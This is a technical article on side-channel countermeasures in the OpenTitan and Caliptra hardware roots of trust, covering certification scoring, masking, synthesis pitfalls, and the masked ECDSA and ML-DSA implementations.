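Caliptra itself may never be certified. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification to whoever builds a product around it, such as a cloud provider that wants to certify an encrypted link whose keys depend on Caliptra. Each chip maker would need a separate evaluation.

### How an evaluator scores an attack

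To decide whether a product reaches AVA_VAN.5, a laboratory tries to break it and scores each successful attack by the effort and resources it takes, which Common Criteria calls attack potential. The score covers time, expertise, knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips, equipment and "open samples", which are chips that let the attacker run test code or use known keys. The laboratory scores most of these factors twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it on another chip using the known method. The successful attack with the lowest total score determines the result.

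| Points for the cheapest attack | Attackers the product resists | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Saarinen gave this worked example:

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 (under a week) | 6 (under a month) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
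| Knowledge of the design | 4 (sensitive) | 0 (public) |
| Sample chips | 0 (fewer than ten) | 0 (fewer than ten) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Open samples | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The sum is 28, in the moderate band. A product with this weakness could pass AVA_VAN.4 but would miss AVA_VAN.5 by three points.

Four of the 28 points come from the attacker's need for "sensitive" design information, which the manufacturer tries to keep secret. If the design is public, those points are lost and the total falls to 24, which is in the enhanced-basic band, so the product reaches only AVA_VAN.3. To reach AVA_VAN.5, the designers of the open version would need better countermeasures that add seven points to the attack's rating, compared with three for the closed version.

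Whether an attack's rating falls a whole band depends on its starting score. An attack worth 30 points would drop to 26 and stay in the moderate band, and one worth 35 would still count as high. But publication can lower the score by more than the knowledge points, because it also saves the attacker time. Saarinen simulated the public source code of Caliptra's post-quantum core and traced leaks to individual clock cycles and named signals without owning a chip. In the example, faster preparation could remove up to two more points.

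An open design therefore starts at a disadvantage in this scoring system, but the example does not show that open designs are easier to break. The score measures the effort required for an attack that already works. It leaves out the weaknesses that outside reviewers found and designers fixed before fabrication. A closed design also loses its four points for secrecy as soon as someone leaks its documents. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* similarly warns that if the security of a strong cipher depends on a global secret, attackers will turn to theft or bribery. Publishing the source code does not reveal the physical layout, so if an attack depends on knowing where a certain register is on the die, an evaluator could still award points for that knowledge.

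### How a chip maker can weaken the design without changing the code

A chip built from the unmodified public source code can still leak secrets through side channels. The first risk is synthesis, in which software turns the source code into a network of logic gates. The synthesis tool tries to make the circuit smaller or faster while keeping the same outputs, but it does not account for which signals have to stay apart.

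A masked AND gate shows how this can go wrong. It multiplies two secret bits, a and b, each split into two shares, so that a = a₀ XOR a₁ and b = b₀ XOR b₁. With a fresh random bit r, the version that Saarinen presented computes the two shares of the result as:

x₀ = (a₀ AND b₀) XOR r XOR (a₀ AND b₁)

x₁ = (a₁ AND b₀) XOR r XOR (a₁ AND b₁)

The circuit has to work from left to right, so that r hides the first product before the second one joins it. A synthesis tool may notice that it can save a gate by rewriting the first line:

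x₀ = r XOR (a₀ AND (b₀ XOR b₁))

The output is unchanged for every input, so every functional test still passes. But one wire in the circuit now carries b₀ XOR b₁, which is the unmasked secret bit b.

OpenTitan's guidelines warn about two similar optimisations, one of which is retiming, in which the synthesis tool moves registers to even out delays. A register often separates two shares in time, and moving it can remove that separation. The guidelines tell designers to build masked logic from special components and to turn retiming off.

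Fine-grained clock gating can also weaken the protection. It saves power by withholding the clock from any register bit that isn't about to change. To do this, the gate has to compare the old bit with the new one, and the result is exactly what an attacker using power analysis tries to measure. The extra switching amplifies the leak. For modules that handle secrets, the guidelines therefore allow clock gating only of the whole module. In Caliptra, the integrator can replace the clock gates, according to CHIPS Alliance, and also supplies the technology-specific modules for synthesis. Both are normal steps in moving a design to a foundry's process, but they make the final circuit partly dependent on components that are not in the public code.

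The chip's layout can also cause two shares to interact, even when the gates keep them separate, because wires that run side by side affect each other electrically.

Masking also depends on good random numbers. Suppose a flawed source makes each mask bit 1 in 60% of runs. The masked bit is then 1 in 60% of runs when the secret is 0, and in 40% when the secret is 1. The difference in average power is a fifth of what an unmasked bit would show, so the attacker needs only about 25 times as many traces as with no masking. CHIPS Alliance lets the integrator decide whether to enable Caliptra's internal random source. OpenTitan publishes the digital part of its generator, and its *CSRNG HWIP Technical Specification* describes how it works with an entropy source to meet German and US standards. The physical noise source comes from the chip maker or a supplier.

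The remaining decisions concern other physical attacks and the factory:

- **Fuse shielding.** CHIPS Alliance requires protection strong enough that reading the UDS fuses destroys the part. The fuses themselves are foundry components, so the chip maker has to choose ones that meet this requirement.
- **Sensors.** Sensors for voltage, light and similar disturbances mainly counter fault attacks. OpenTitan's guidelines leave their calibration to the security team and the silicon supplier, because a sensor that is too sensitive fires constantly and makes good chips fail, while a lax one never fires. Chip makers may also want a fuse that disables a faulty sensor, which an attacker could try to use as an off switch.
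- **Provisioning.** CHIPS Alliance tells chip makers to consider whether a machine on the production line could put the same UDS into several chips. Chips with the same UDS and obfuscation key would have the same permanent identity, and a thief who extracted it from one could impersonate them all.

### What a buyer can check

A buyer can see from the public source code what the chip maker was supposed to build, but confirming that the chip matches that code is much harder. Attestation covers firmware and settings, and a valid certificate shows only that the chip maker vouched for the device.

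| Chip maker's decision | What a buyer can check alone | What the chip maker would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and layout | Leakage of a purchased chip, with difficulty | Gate-level design, layout and tool settings |
| Random source | Very little | Test data from the noise source, or a validation certificate |
| Fuse shielding | Destructive inspection of samples by a specialist laboratory | Specifications of the fuse component |
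| Sensors | Whether glitches on sample chips trigger a response | Trip levels and calibration records |
| Provisioning | Duplicate identities among the buyer's own chips | Access for a factory audit |

Two Caliptra chips with the same UDS have the same IDevID public keys, so a company with thousands of chips can easily check for duplicates by comparing the keys. This check cannot detect a duplicate that went to another customer.

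Leakage is harder to measure on a production chip than in a development laboratory. According to lowRISC, OpenTitan's test firmware raises the voltage on one pin when the sensitive operation begins, which signals the oscilloscope to record. An outsider testing Caliptra would want similar firmware, but Caliptra accepts only firmware that the chip maker has signed. Without the chip maker's help, the tester has to find the right moment in a noisy recording and use whatever commands the normal firmware offers. If the tester finds no leakage under those conditions, the reason could be that they looked in the wrong place.

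Some of the guidance on building a secure chip is also private. lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026) lists integration checklists and Common Criteria documents among the material available to OpenTitan members. Chip makers can pay to join. Non-profit and public organisations that want to contribute can join free and negotiate their benefits, so a research institute or regulator might get access that way.

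Certification would fill many of these gaps. A Common Criteria laboratory tests the finished chip and can see confidential design documents, and both of OpenTitan's target profiles require checks on security at the chip's development sites. The buyer would then rely on the laboratory's judgement for that version of the chip. A buyer of AI accelerators that contain Caliptra could ask for an evaluation under PP-0117, which covers secure subsystems in larger chips.

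No side-channel evaluation of Caliptra in finished silicon appears to be public, although chip makers may have commissioned private ones. The leakage results that Saarinen presented in 2025 came from simulation and an FPGA, a programmable chip used to try out hardware designs. Such tests can show that a design leaks, but not how many traces an attacker would need against a server processor. lowRISC calls tests on the fabricated chip the "definitive step" for OpenTitan because they include realistic noise, analog countermeasures such as a jittering clock, and interactions among all the chip's parts. The extra noise in a finished Caliptra chip could make an attack much harder than on an FPGA, but a mistake in synthesis or layout could make it easier.

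## Countermeasures in OpenTitan

Three blocks in OpenTitan handle most operations on secret keys. The AES core encrypts data, the KMAC core hashes data and derives keys, and OTBN generates signatures. The AES and KMAC cores are masked in hardware, while most of OTBN's masking is in the software it runs. All three use two shares, which gives first-order protection. lowRISC's *Security IP* lists them among the blocks that ship in commercial devices. The other countermeasures keep the two shares apart in a real circuit or make any remaining leak harder to measure.

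### A masked AND gate and a glitch

Masked AND gates must combine different shares, and the AES and KMAC cores use domain-oriented masking (DOM), a method by Gross and colleagues, to do this. A domain is a part of the circuit that works with only one share of each value. When a calculation needs shares from both domains, the circuit hides their product with a fresh random bit and holds the result in a register until the next clock cycle.

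Take two secret bits, a = a₀ XOR a₁ and b = b₀ XOR b₁, and a random bit r. The circuit first computes two products across the domains and stores them in registers:

u = (a₀ AND b₁) XOR r

v = (a₁ AND b₀) XOR r

In the next cycle it completes the two shares of the result:

c₀ = (a₀ AND b₀) XOR u

c₁ = (a₁ AND b₁) XOR v

Suppose a and b are both 1, with shares a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0, b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, and r is 1. Then u = 0 and v = 1, so c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. Their XOR is 1, which equals a AND b. If r is 0, then c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0, and their XOR is still 1.

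The algebra matches the masked gate that Saarinen presented. The difference is the registers, which deal with glitches, the brief wrong values that a gate can output before it settles. Glitches don't appear in the formulas. They occur because signals travel through wires at different speeds, and they use power like any other change in a gate's output.

Without registers, the same gate can expose the secret bit b. If every wire starts at 0 and r arrives late, the wire for c₀ initially carries (a₀ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁), which equals a₀ AND b, with no mask on b. The wire stays at 0 when b is 0, but when b is 1 it takes the value of a₀ and flips in half of those runs.

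| Secret bit b | Average flips before r arrives | Average flips when r arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The settled value of c₀ is perfectly random in both cases, but the average power differs, so ordinary correlation analysis can recover b. With the registers, a late r can expose only a₀ AND b₁, which combines one share of a with one share of b. If a and b are masked independently, the average of that product doesn't depend on their values.

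Masking makes the circuit larger and slower. *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design*, an Electronic Design article by two lowRISC engineers, puts a masked AND gate at 10 to 20 times the size of an ordinary one. The masked gate also takes several clock cycles.

### The AES core

AES encrypts a 16-byte block in 10 to 14 rounds. Most steps in a round only move bits or XOR them, and the core performs these on each share separately. The exception is the S-box, a substitution table for bytes, which OpenTitan builds as a small arithmetic circuit from DOM gates. One S-box evaluation takes five clock cycles and uses 28 pseudo-random bits, according to Teros Technology's *Entity*, a copy of comments from the source code. OpenTitan reports that encrypting a block with a 128-bit key takes 56 cycles, compared with 12 for the unmasked version.

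The original DOM paper treats some of the S-box's registers as optional. The code change described in Open Se Cura's *Improve DOM S-Box* added these registers and held back the random bits until the circuit needed them, so that internal wires would switch only in the cycle in which they contribute to the result.

The core has 20 S-boxes, 16 for the data and four for the round keys, and they all work at once. An attacker who targets one byte therefore records the activity of the other 19 S-boxes as noise. The noise complements masking because it is especially effective against attacks that combine shares.

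The masks come from a pseudo-random generator. Anyone who learned its internal state could calculate later masks and remove them, so the core reseeds it from the chip's entropy source whenever a new key arrives and again after a number of blocks chosen by software. The settings in OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification* differ in entropy use by a factor of about 8,000, so two products with the same core can differ greatly in how long they use one seed.

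The core also fills its registers with pseudo-random data after use. Clearing a register to zero would flip exactly the bits that were 1, which would let an attacker learn how many there were. The core overwrites its working state the same way in the last round of each encryption, so the next block doesn't directly replace the previous one.

The AES core masks data internally, but the data enters and leaves unmasked. This is acceptable for ciphertext but not if the output is itself a key, so OpenTitan warns against using the core to derive one key from another. Chip makers can switch the masking off when they build the core, or choose an older masked S-box that is smaller and faster. OpenTitan keeps that S-box for reference but discourages its use because a published attack may work against it.

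The current source code adds GCM, a mode that encrypts data and also computes an authentication tag. OpenTitan also masks the tag computation, using a separate multiplier for each share of the computation's internal key. An attacker who learned that internal key could forge tags but could not recover the AES key.

### The KMAC core

The key manager uses the KMAC core to derive the chip's identity keys, so the most valuable secrets pass through that core. The core runs Keccak, the function on which the SHA-3 hash standard is based. Keccak scrambles a 1,600-bit state in 24 rounds. Only one step in each round, called chi, uses AND gates, but it needs 1,600 of them.

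OpenTitan uses 800 DOM gates, each twice per round. According to OpenTitan, a round takes four clock cycles and a full run takes 96. Masking more than doubles the area of the round logic, and according to lowRISC's figures, the masked core hashes at about 40% of the speed of the unmasked one.

The gates need 800 fresh random bits at a time. A generator based on Bivium, a small stream cipher, can produce that many every cycle. If no fresh randomness is available, the gates stall. The core can reseed the generator automatically after a set number of key uses, as OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* explains.

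Unlike the AES core, KMAC can keep a secret in shares from start to finish. The key manager supplies the key in two shares, and KMAC returns the result in two shares. One derived key can then be the input for the next without being unmasked, which is why OpenTitan uses KMAC for its chain of identity keys.

This protection partly depends on software settings. KMAC has a fast mode in which it stops using fresh randomness unless it is processing a secret key. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* warns against this mode where side-channel resistance matters, because the key may still leak into the power trace. A separate setting masks the message as it enters the core. Kim, the OpenTitan engineer who added this setting in a change titled *Message Masking*, explained that it makes the moments when the prefix, key and message enter the core harder to tell apart. This makes it harder for an attacker to locate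 the part of a trace that involves the key. The setting uses some extra power.

### OTBN and elliptic-curve signatures

OTBN, a small processor with 256-bit registers, has no masked arithmetic circuits in the production chip, so programmers have to write code that keeps the shares apart. The hardware helps by delivering keys from the key manager in two shares over a private connection, and by letting code read random numbers from a local generator without waiting. OTBN also has no cache and doesn't predict which instruction comes next, so it avoids the timing differences that those features cause in ordinary processors.

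The most important protection is blanking, in which OTBN forces unused paths to zero. In a simple processor without blanking, the contents of a register can spread into the adder, the multiplier and other units even if the current instruction uses only one of them. Two shares could then combine in a unit whose output isn't used. According to OpenTitan, the signals that control blanking come directly from registers because glitches in those signals could briefly let data through a path that should be blanked.

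Even with blanking, careless code can combine shares and accidentally let one unmask the other. OpenTitan's *OTBN Assembly Style Guide* forbids overwriting one share with the other, using both in one instruction without extra masking, or using them in successive instructions. If the program has no other work to put between an instruction that uses one share and an instruction that uses the other, the programmer adds a dummy instruction.

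An elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) uses two secrets, the private key and a number k that must be new and random for each signature. The chip multiplies a fixed point P on the curve by k, working through k bit by bit. Anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key from it with simple arithmetic. Even a few bits of k per signature are enough if the attacker collects many signatures. OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN* reports that tests with known values of k during development showed that the code leaked how many zeros k started with, and that the engineers fixed the leak.

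The code now hides k in two ways, which OpenTitan describes for the P-256 curve. First, it splits k into two random numbers that add up to k. At each step, the current bits of the two numbers add up to 0, 1 or 2, so the program needs both P and 2P. Second, it performs an addition at every step so that the sequence of operations never changes.

The code also adds a random multiple of the curve's order, n, to k. Adding P to itself n times leads back to the starting point, so k and k + m × n give the same result for any whole number m. If n were 13 and k were 5, the chip could use 18, 31 or 44 instead. In binary these are 10010, 11111 and 101100, so the bits an attacker might recover change with each run. OpenTitan's m has 64 bits, which lengthens a 256-bit k to 320 bits, so the main loop runs 320 times instead of 256.

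The P-384 curve needs a longer random factor, of 194 bits, to mask all of k. Its order starts with 194 ones, which makes it almost a power of two. Adding a short multiple of the order to k changes the top and bottom bits but leaves many in the middle unchanged.

The program also randomizes the stored form of P and 2P at every step. It stores each point as three numbers whose ratios define the point, so it can multiply all three by a random value without changing the point. An attacker who knows P still can't predict the bits in the registers. The final part of the signature computation, which uses the private key directly, works on shares. For RSA, the library masks the exponent and blinds the number it raises to that exponent.

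### The cryptography library

Keys also pass through software on OpenTitan's main processor, which has no masked arithmetic of its own. The cryptography library copies key shares between memory and the hardware blocks, and each copy is another chance to measure them. OpenTitan gives the library special versions of a few basic functions:

- **Copying in random order.** The function hardened_memcpy moves the words of a buffer in a new order each time, and the library fills OTBN's memory in random order too. Suppose a 256-bit key has two shares of eight words each. An attacker who wants to combine the matching words has to guess when each one moved, and any chosen pair of moments is right in only one run out of 64. Masking alone would leave both words at fixed times.
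- **Filling buffers with random data.** The function hardened_memshred writes random values into a buffer before a secret goes there. If the buffer held zeros, storing a share would flip one bit for every 1 in it. With random contents, the number of flips no longer depends on the share. This also prevents one share from landing directly on top of the other.
- **Comparing and combining in random order.** Two further functions compare buffers or XOR them in random order, and the XOR function mixes in extra randomness.

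The library also shuffles key processing in HMAC, which OpenTitan bases on the older SHA-2 standard. lowRISC lists no masking for the HMAC block, so shuffling matters more there than in KMAC. Since shuffling only weakens a leak, the KMAC core is a better choice for keys that need strong protection.

### Why the first OTBN cannot sign with a hardened ML-DSA

The OTBN in production chips has 8 KiB of instruction memory and 4 KiB of data memory, according to OpenTitan's documentation. A single ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, which is too big for the data memory. Earlier research found that the program alone needs 21 to 32 KiB, even without side-channel protection.

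ML-DSA is also hard to run on this OTBN because it hashes large amounts of data and OTBN has no link to the KMAC core. OTBN could compute the hashes in software, which would need more memory and time, or the main processor could move data between the two blocks, which would expose intermediate values to ordinary software. lowRISC also notes that OTBN's arithmetic suits very large numbers, while ML-DSA uses many small ones, and that the chip cannot convert efficiently between different kinds of masks. The main processor can run ML-DSA by itself, but without the protection OTBN is supposed to provide.

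ML-DSA works with polynomials, which are lists of 256 whole numbers modulo 8,380,417. To sign, the chip draws a random vector of polynomials y and multiplies it by a public matrix A. It hashes part of the result together with the message to get a challenge c, and then computes:

z = y + c × s

Here s is part of the private key, and z goes into the signature. If z is too large, publishing it would reveal something about s, so the chip starts again with a new y. Signing with ML-DSA-87 takes 3.85 attempts on average. Like k in an elliptic-curve signature, y must stay secret, because anyone who knows y, c and z can work out s. A hardened program therefore has to keep both s and y in shares.

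### Converting between masks

ML-DSA is hard to mask because it needs XOR shares for hashing but additive shares for polynomial arithmetic. For example, the secret 5 could be split into 12 and 9, whose XOR is 5, or into 12 and 10, whose sum is 5 modulo 17. The program must repeatedly convert between the two kinds of shares without ever computing the secret itself.

Both conversions can use a masked adder, a circuit that adds two XOR-shared numbers and returns the sum in XOR shares. To convert addition shares to XOR shares, the chip splits each addition share into XOR shares and adds the two shared numbers in the masked adder, which returns the secret in XOR shares. To convert XOR shares to addition shares, the chip chooses a random number, subtracts it from the secret inside the masked adder, and unmasks the difference. The random number and the difference are the two addition shares, and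 the difference alone reveals nothing about the secret.

These conversions are slow in software because every carry in an addition depends on AND operations, each of which needs masking. lowRISC and ETH Zürich measured a masked version of ML-DSA-65, the next smaller variant, on an OTBN with more memory but none of the other changes. Signing took 107 million clock cycles, about 24 times as many as the 4.5 million it took without masking. The two conversions and the masked addition accounted for 89% of the extra time.

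OpenTitan has therefore designed a masking accelerator that performs masked additions and both conversions on eight 32-bit numbers at once. According to OpenTitan, a masked addition on all eight takes 14 cycles, and a conversion usually takes 22 or 23. The accelerator combines two-share masking with shuffling, and lowRISC has checked the masking with formal tools.

Most of the extra area goes to memory, though. lowRISC gives these estimates, in units of one small logic gate:

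| Addition to OTBN | Extra area | Increase over the first OTBN |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction memory, from 8 to 16 KiB | 50,000 | 8% |
| Data memory, from 4 to 32 KiB | 440,000 | 72% |
| Link to the KMAC core | 35,000 | 6% |
| Vector instructions | 23,000 | 4% |
| Masking accelerator | 57,000 | 9% |

OTBN roughly doubles in size. The vector instructions shorten the program by processing eight 32-bit numbers in one register at once, but they lower OTBN's maximum clock speed by 13% in lowRISC's test with a modern process. This matters little for a discrete chip at 100 MHz but more for a root of trust inside a fast processor. The KMAC link passes data in shares in both directions, so the hash inputs and outputs can stay masked.

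### Fitting the program into 32 KiB

A straightforward hardened version of ML-DSA-87 signing would need 164 KiB of data memory. The matrix A alone takes up 56 KiB, because it has 56 polynomials of 1 KiB each when every coefficient is stored in a 32-bit word. Masking also doubles the space for every secret polynomial. lowRISC's engineers got the total below 32 KiB, mainly by recomputing values instead of storing them.

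The chip can regenerate the matrix A from a short seed, so the program creates each piece when it needs it and then discards it. It can do the same with y, but must then compute y twice in each attempt. Each number fits into 24 bits, so packing the numbers closely takes a quarter less space than storing them in 32-bit words. The program also reuses memory once it no longer needs the contents. Bos, Renes and Sprenkels had shown that such methods can reduce the memory use of an unprotected version to 8.1 KiB plus the keys, but lowRISC found that following them strictly would make signing too slow and chose a compromise.

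OTBN's new random generator can also reduce memory use. A program can save the generator's state and restore it later to reproduce the same random numbers, so it doesn't have to store a share made up only of those numbers. The saved state is then as sensitive as the share it replaces. The main processor has to enable this feature before an OTBN program can use it. Half of the new data memory, 16 KiB, is private, so the main processor cannot read it.

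The shorter vector instructions and the hardware for hashing and mask conversion reduce the program code enough to fit key generation, signing and verification into 16 KiB. lowRISC had earlier estimated the code size at slightly more than 14 KiB.

### How much slower masked signing is

The published slowdown figures vary widely because they compare different things. lowRISC engineers write in Electronic Design that masking in software alone makes ML-DSA-87 more than ten times slower, and that the slowdown with the accelerators is 2 to 4 times in preliminary measurements. The measured factor of 24 for ML-DSA-65 is consistent with the software-only figure. lowRISC also gives a figure of about 100 times for software masking, assuming that vector instructions and the KMAC link have already made the unprotected program much faster but have not sped up the mask conversions.

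lowRISC's most favourable figure, a slowdown below 30% with the accelerators, is doubtful. It is based on a signing time of 1.2 million cycles, but elsewhere in the same article lowRISC gives 1.2 million cycles as the time for just one attempt. Since a signature takes almost four attempts on average, the range of 2 to 4 times is more credible.

In the finished program, one signing attempt takes about 800,000 cycles. An average signature would take about 3.1 million cycles, or 31 milliseconds at 100 MHz, but one that needs many attempts could take several times as long. Verification takes about 300,000 cycles, or 3 milliseconds, and needs no masking because it uses only public data. The new OTBN easily meets OpenTitan's target of finishing secure boot, including two signature verifications, within 100 milliseconds. Signing is not part of a normal boot, and OpenTitan plans to handle attestation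 after a firmware update in a separate restart.

### What is in silicon

The production chip contains none of the ML-DSA hardware. The new OTBN is still under development, according to its documentation, but the source code for the masked signing program is public.

| Part | In production Earl Grey chips | Added to the source code since |
|---|---|---|
| AES core | Two-share encryption and key expansion | GCM with masked tag computation |
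| KMAC core | Two-share hashing and key derivation | Link to OTBN |
| OTBN | Blanking, keys in two shares, 8 KiB and 4 KiB memories | Vector instructions, masking accelerator, 16 KiB and 32 KiB memories |
| Signing programs | Hardened elliptic-curve and RSA code | Masked ML-DSA-87 |

The signing programs and the rest of the cryptography library are software, so a product may run a different version from the one OpenTitan currently documents. An update can improve the elliptic-curve code in a Chromebook that has already shipped, but it can't add a masking accelerator.

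OpenTitan keeps most of the ML-DSA masking in software because researchers are still finding better ways to mask lattice schemes. The hardware contains only the well-understood parts. The published work lowRISC relied on did not include a masked method for drawing the secret polynomials that complies with the US standard, so lowRISC had to develop one. That method has had less outside scrutiny than the rest of the masking. lowRISC still has to measure the complete program's leakage on an FPGA. The formal check of the accelerator cannot rule out that the surrounding software brings two shares together.

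### What two shares leave open

First-order masking does not stop an attacker who combines the leakage of both shares. The AES and KMAC cores process both shares in the same clock cycle, so the variance of the power measured at a single point in time can reveal the secret. Software on OTBN usually processes the shares one after the other, so the attacker has to find two points in time but faces less noise from parallel activity.

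The lowRISC engineers expect such leakage to disappear in the measurement noise in most cases. According to OpenTitan's AES documentation, however, the core might still be vulnerable to higher-order attacks. The noise depends on the chip and the attacker's equipment, and an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation allows the laboratory to open the package and look for the spot with the least noise. Whether two shares are enough therefore depends on how many traces an attack needs on the finished chip, which cannot be determined from the design alone.

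A third share would make these attacks much harder, but each DOM gate would then need nine products instead of four, and three random bits instead of one, so the KMAC core's 800 gates would use 2,400 random bits at a time.

Masking also fails if an attacker can read both shares from a single trace, perhaps after practising on a chip with known keys. New random masks in the next run don't help, because the attacker already has the secret. OpenTitan's design guidelines call for processing secrets at least 32 bits at a time, which makes individual bits harder to read.

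Fault attacks, which disturb a calculation to make it go wrong, need separate defences. The AES core has no hardware protection against faults in the data it processes, so the library decrypts each result and compares it with the input. It also verifies each elliptic-curve signature after creating it. The ML-DSA program does not have such checks yet. Verifying every signature would increase the average signing time by about 10%, while signing everything twice would double it.

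## Countermeasures in Caliptra

Caliptra performs its cryptography in separate hardware cores, each built for one kind of calculation. The designers chose the protection for each core separately, and CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification shows that it ranges from masking to none. Firmware may run only one core at a time, and running more than one causes a fatal error. This also means that no other core in the block adds noise to a side-channel measurement.

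| Core | Secrets it handles | Protection | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 | None intended | None | None |
| SHA-3 | Few | No requirement | None |
| HMAC | UDS and the secrets derived from it | First-order masking | 10% more time |
| ECC | ECDSA private keys | Random point form, blinding, masked final step | 50% more time for the main step |
| AES | Encryption keys | OpenTitan's masking | Not given |
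| De-obfuscation engine | Obfuscation key, UDS, field entropy | None listed | None |
| Adams Bridge | ML-DSA and ML-KEM private keys | Partial masking and shuffling | About 6 times the logic, 37% more signing time |

### HMAC

The HMAC core uses the SHA-512 hash function and derives nearly every secret in Caliptra's chain, starting from the UDS. Its masking follows a paper by McEvoy and colleagues on power analysis of this kind of HMAC and how to prevent it.

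One run of SHA-512 uses 6,432 random bits for masking, and an HMAC calculation needs at least four runs, so at least 25,728 bits. The core generates these from a 384-bit seed with a 74-bit linear-feedback shift register. At each step, the register shifts its bits one place and fills the gap with the XOR of some of them. For example, a 4-bit register that XORs its last two bits goes from 1000 to 0100, 0010, 1001 and so on, through all 15 non-zero states before it repeats.

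CHIPS Alliance cites earlier research for the claim that these bits are random enough for masking. They are close to evenly distributed, which is the main requirement for first-order masking. But each bit is an XOR of earlier ones, so masks from different moments are related, which could help an attacker who combines several points of a trace. CHIPS Alliance claims only first-order protection, which adds 10% more time and almost no extra area.

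The masking matters most when one fixed key is combined with many different inputs, which happens in ECDSA signing but not during boot. The ECC core has its own masked HMAC circuit, which computes the secret number k for each signature from the private key and the message hash. An attacker can therefore collect traces of one private key combined with many known messages.

### When a hash function handles a secret

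CHIPS Alliance gives three reasons for leaving the SHA-2 cores unprotected. Hash functions have no secret key, so an attacker could only learn the message. The same message always produces the same power pattern, leaving no variation for correlation analysis to use. If the message changes each time, the attacker gets only one trace of each message, which is rarely enough in noisy hardware.

This reasoning holds for most of what these cores do, because an attacker may already know the firmware, boot measurements and messages for signing that they hash. It does not hold when the input combines a fixed secret with known data that changes, because correlation analysis then works as it does against a cipher. HMAC has such an input, so CHIPS Alliance masks it.

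ML-DSA signing is another. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* shows that the post-quantum core has its own circuit for Keccak, the function behind SHA-3. Near the start of each signature, this circuit computes:

ρ′ = H(K ‖ rnd ‖ μ)

K is a fixed part of the private key. An attacker can often calculate μ, which is a hash of the message and the public key. The firmware supplies either fresh random data or all zeros for rnd. Together the three values are 1,024 bits long and fit into a single Keccak input block, so the circuit mixes the secret K with known data from the first round.

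The result ρ′ determines y, the random vector that hides the private key in the signature. If rnd is zero, anyone who learns K can calculate y and then the main part of the private key from a published signature. If rnd is random, K alone is not enough, and the attacker also can't predict the values inside the circuit. The choice of rnd is therefore an important countermeasure, and it is up to whoever writes the ROM code and firmware. CHIPS Alliance describes which steps of the polynomial arithmetic are masked and which are shuffled, but its account doesn't cover Keccak.

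Key generation also hashes a secret 32-byte seed that never changes. The argument about identical power patterns applies, but averaging 10,000 recordings would reduce the noise amplitude by a factor of 100, so a single-trace attack is more realistic than one would conclude from that argument.

The separate SHA-3 core has no side-channel requirement because the messages are not secret in one of its two uses, and CHIPS Alliance says hardening "would not be meaningful" in the other, a public-key encryption scheme for storage drives called HPKE. CHIPS Alliance does not elaborate, but HPKE normally sets up a new secret for each exchange, so an attacker would get few traces of any one secret.

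### Elliptic-curve signatures

For ECDSA, the core multiplies a point on the curve by k using a Montgomery ladder, a loop that performs the same operations for every bit of k, so the bits can't be inferred from its timing. As in OpenTitan, the core also randomizes the stored form of the starting point and adds a random multiple of the curve's order to k. The random factor has 192 bits, so the loop runs 576 times instead of 384, a 50% increase.

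OpenTitan uses a 194-bit factor for the same curve because the curve's order begins with 194 ones. By that reasoning, Caliptra's factor is two bits too short and hides the top two bits of k only partly. An attacker would still have to read those bits from a loop with randomized points to exploit this. Chip makers can configure the length of Caliptra's factor.

The final step combines k with the private key:

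signature value = k⁻¹ × (h + r × private key)

The message hash h and the number r are public. CHIPS Alliance found that an attacker could use correlation analysis on this signing step with a small number of traces, so the core splits the private key into random shares during the step. Masking the step adds little overhead because it takes up little of the total signing time.

CHIPS Alliance also ran TVLA on the ECC core and reports no leakage. The private-key test used a modest 20,000 traces, and the message test used 64,000. Each trace has about five million points, of which about 34 would cross the usual threshold of 4.5 by chance, so the testers raised the threshold to 7.

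The message test still produced values beyond 7. The largest, −40, came from processing the message, which is public. But six isolated points with absolute values between 7.3 and 9.1 came from a step labelled "inv_q". The name suggests that this step calculates k⁻¹, and in Caliptra's version of ECDSA, k changes with the message. By chance, only about one test in 80,000 would have even one point beyond 7. The six points don't show that anyone could recover k, but they warranted a follow-up measurement before any conclusion that there was no leakage.

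### Two AES cores

Caliptra contains two AES circuits with very different protection. The general-purpose core, including its masking, comes from OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance describes a formal check and measurements of the part that computes GCM authentication tags.

The formal check used Alma, a tool from Graz University of Technology. Alma reads the network of gates and tests, cycle by cycle, whether any wire could carry a signal that depends on a secret. It took 66 minutes to check a 37-cycle computation. In response to earlier runs, the engineers had blocked unused inputs and added a waiting cycle so that signals settle before the circuit combines the shares. These fixes added only about 160 gates. The tool assumes perfect random numbers, so it can't detect a weak source of masks.

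The engineers measured the core on an FPGA as part of an OpenTitan design, so the results apply to the shared core and not to Caliptra's wiring around it. With masking on, they found no leakage in one phase of the tag computation after ten million traces. Other phases showed peaks, most of which came from public data. One peak appeared when the two shares of the secret hash key entered their registers. The engineers attributed this peak to the FPGA, which can place both shares in the same logic element.

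They repeated the test with the same key in both groups of traces, and the peak disappeared. This shows that the peak depended on the key or the starting value, but a peak caused by a real design flaw would also have disappeared. Alma's result is better evidence for their explanation, because its check included hash-key loading and found no wire that combined the shares.

The second AES circuit is in the de-obfuscation engine, which decrypts the UDS and the field entropy at each cold boot. Its design comes from Secworks, a public collection of cryptographic hardware, and CHIPS Alliance lists no countermeasure for it. The engine therefore appears to process the obfuscation key and the UDS without masking, although the same block contains a masked AES circuit.

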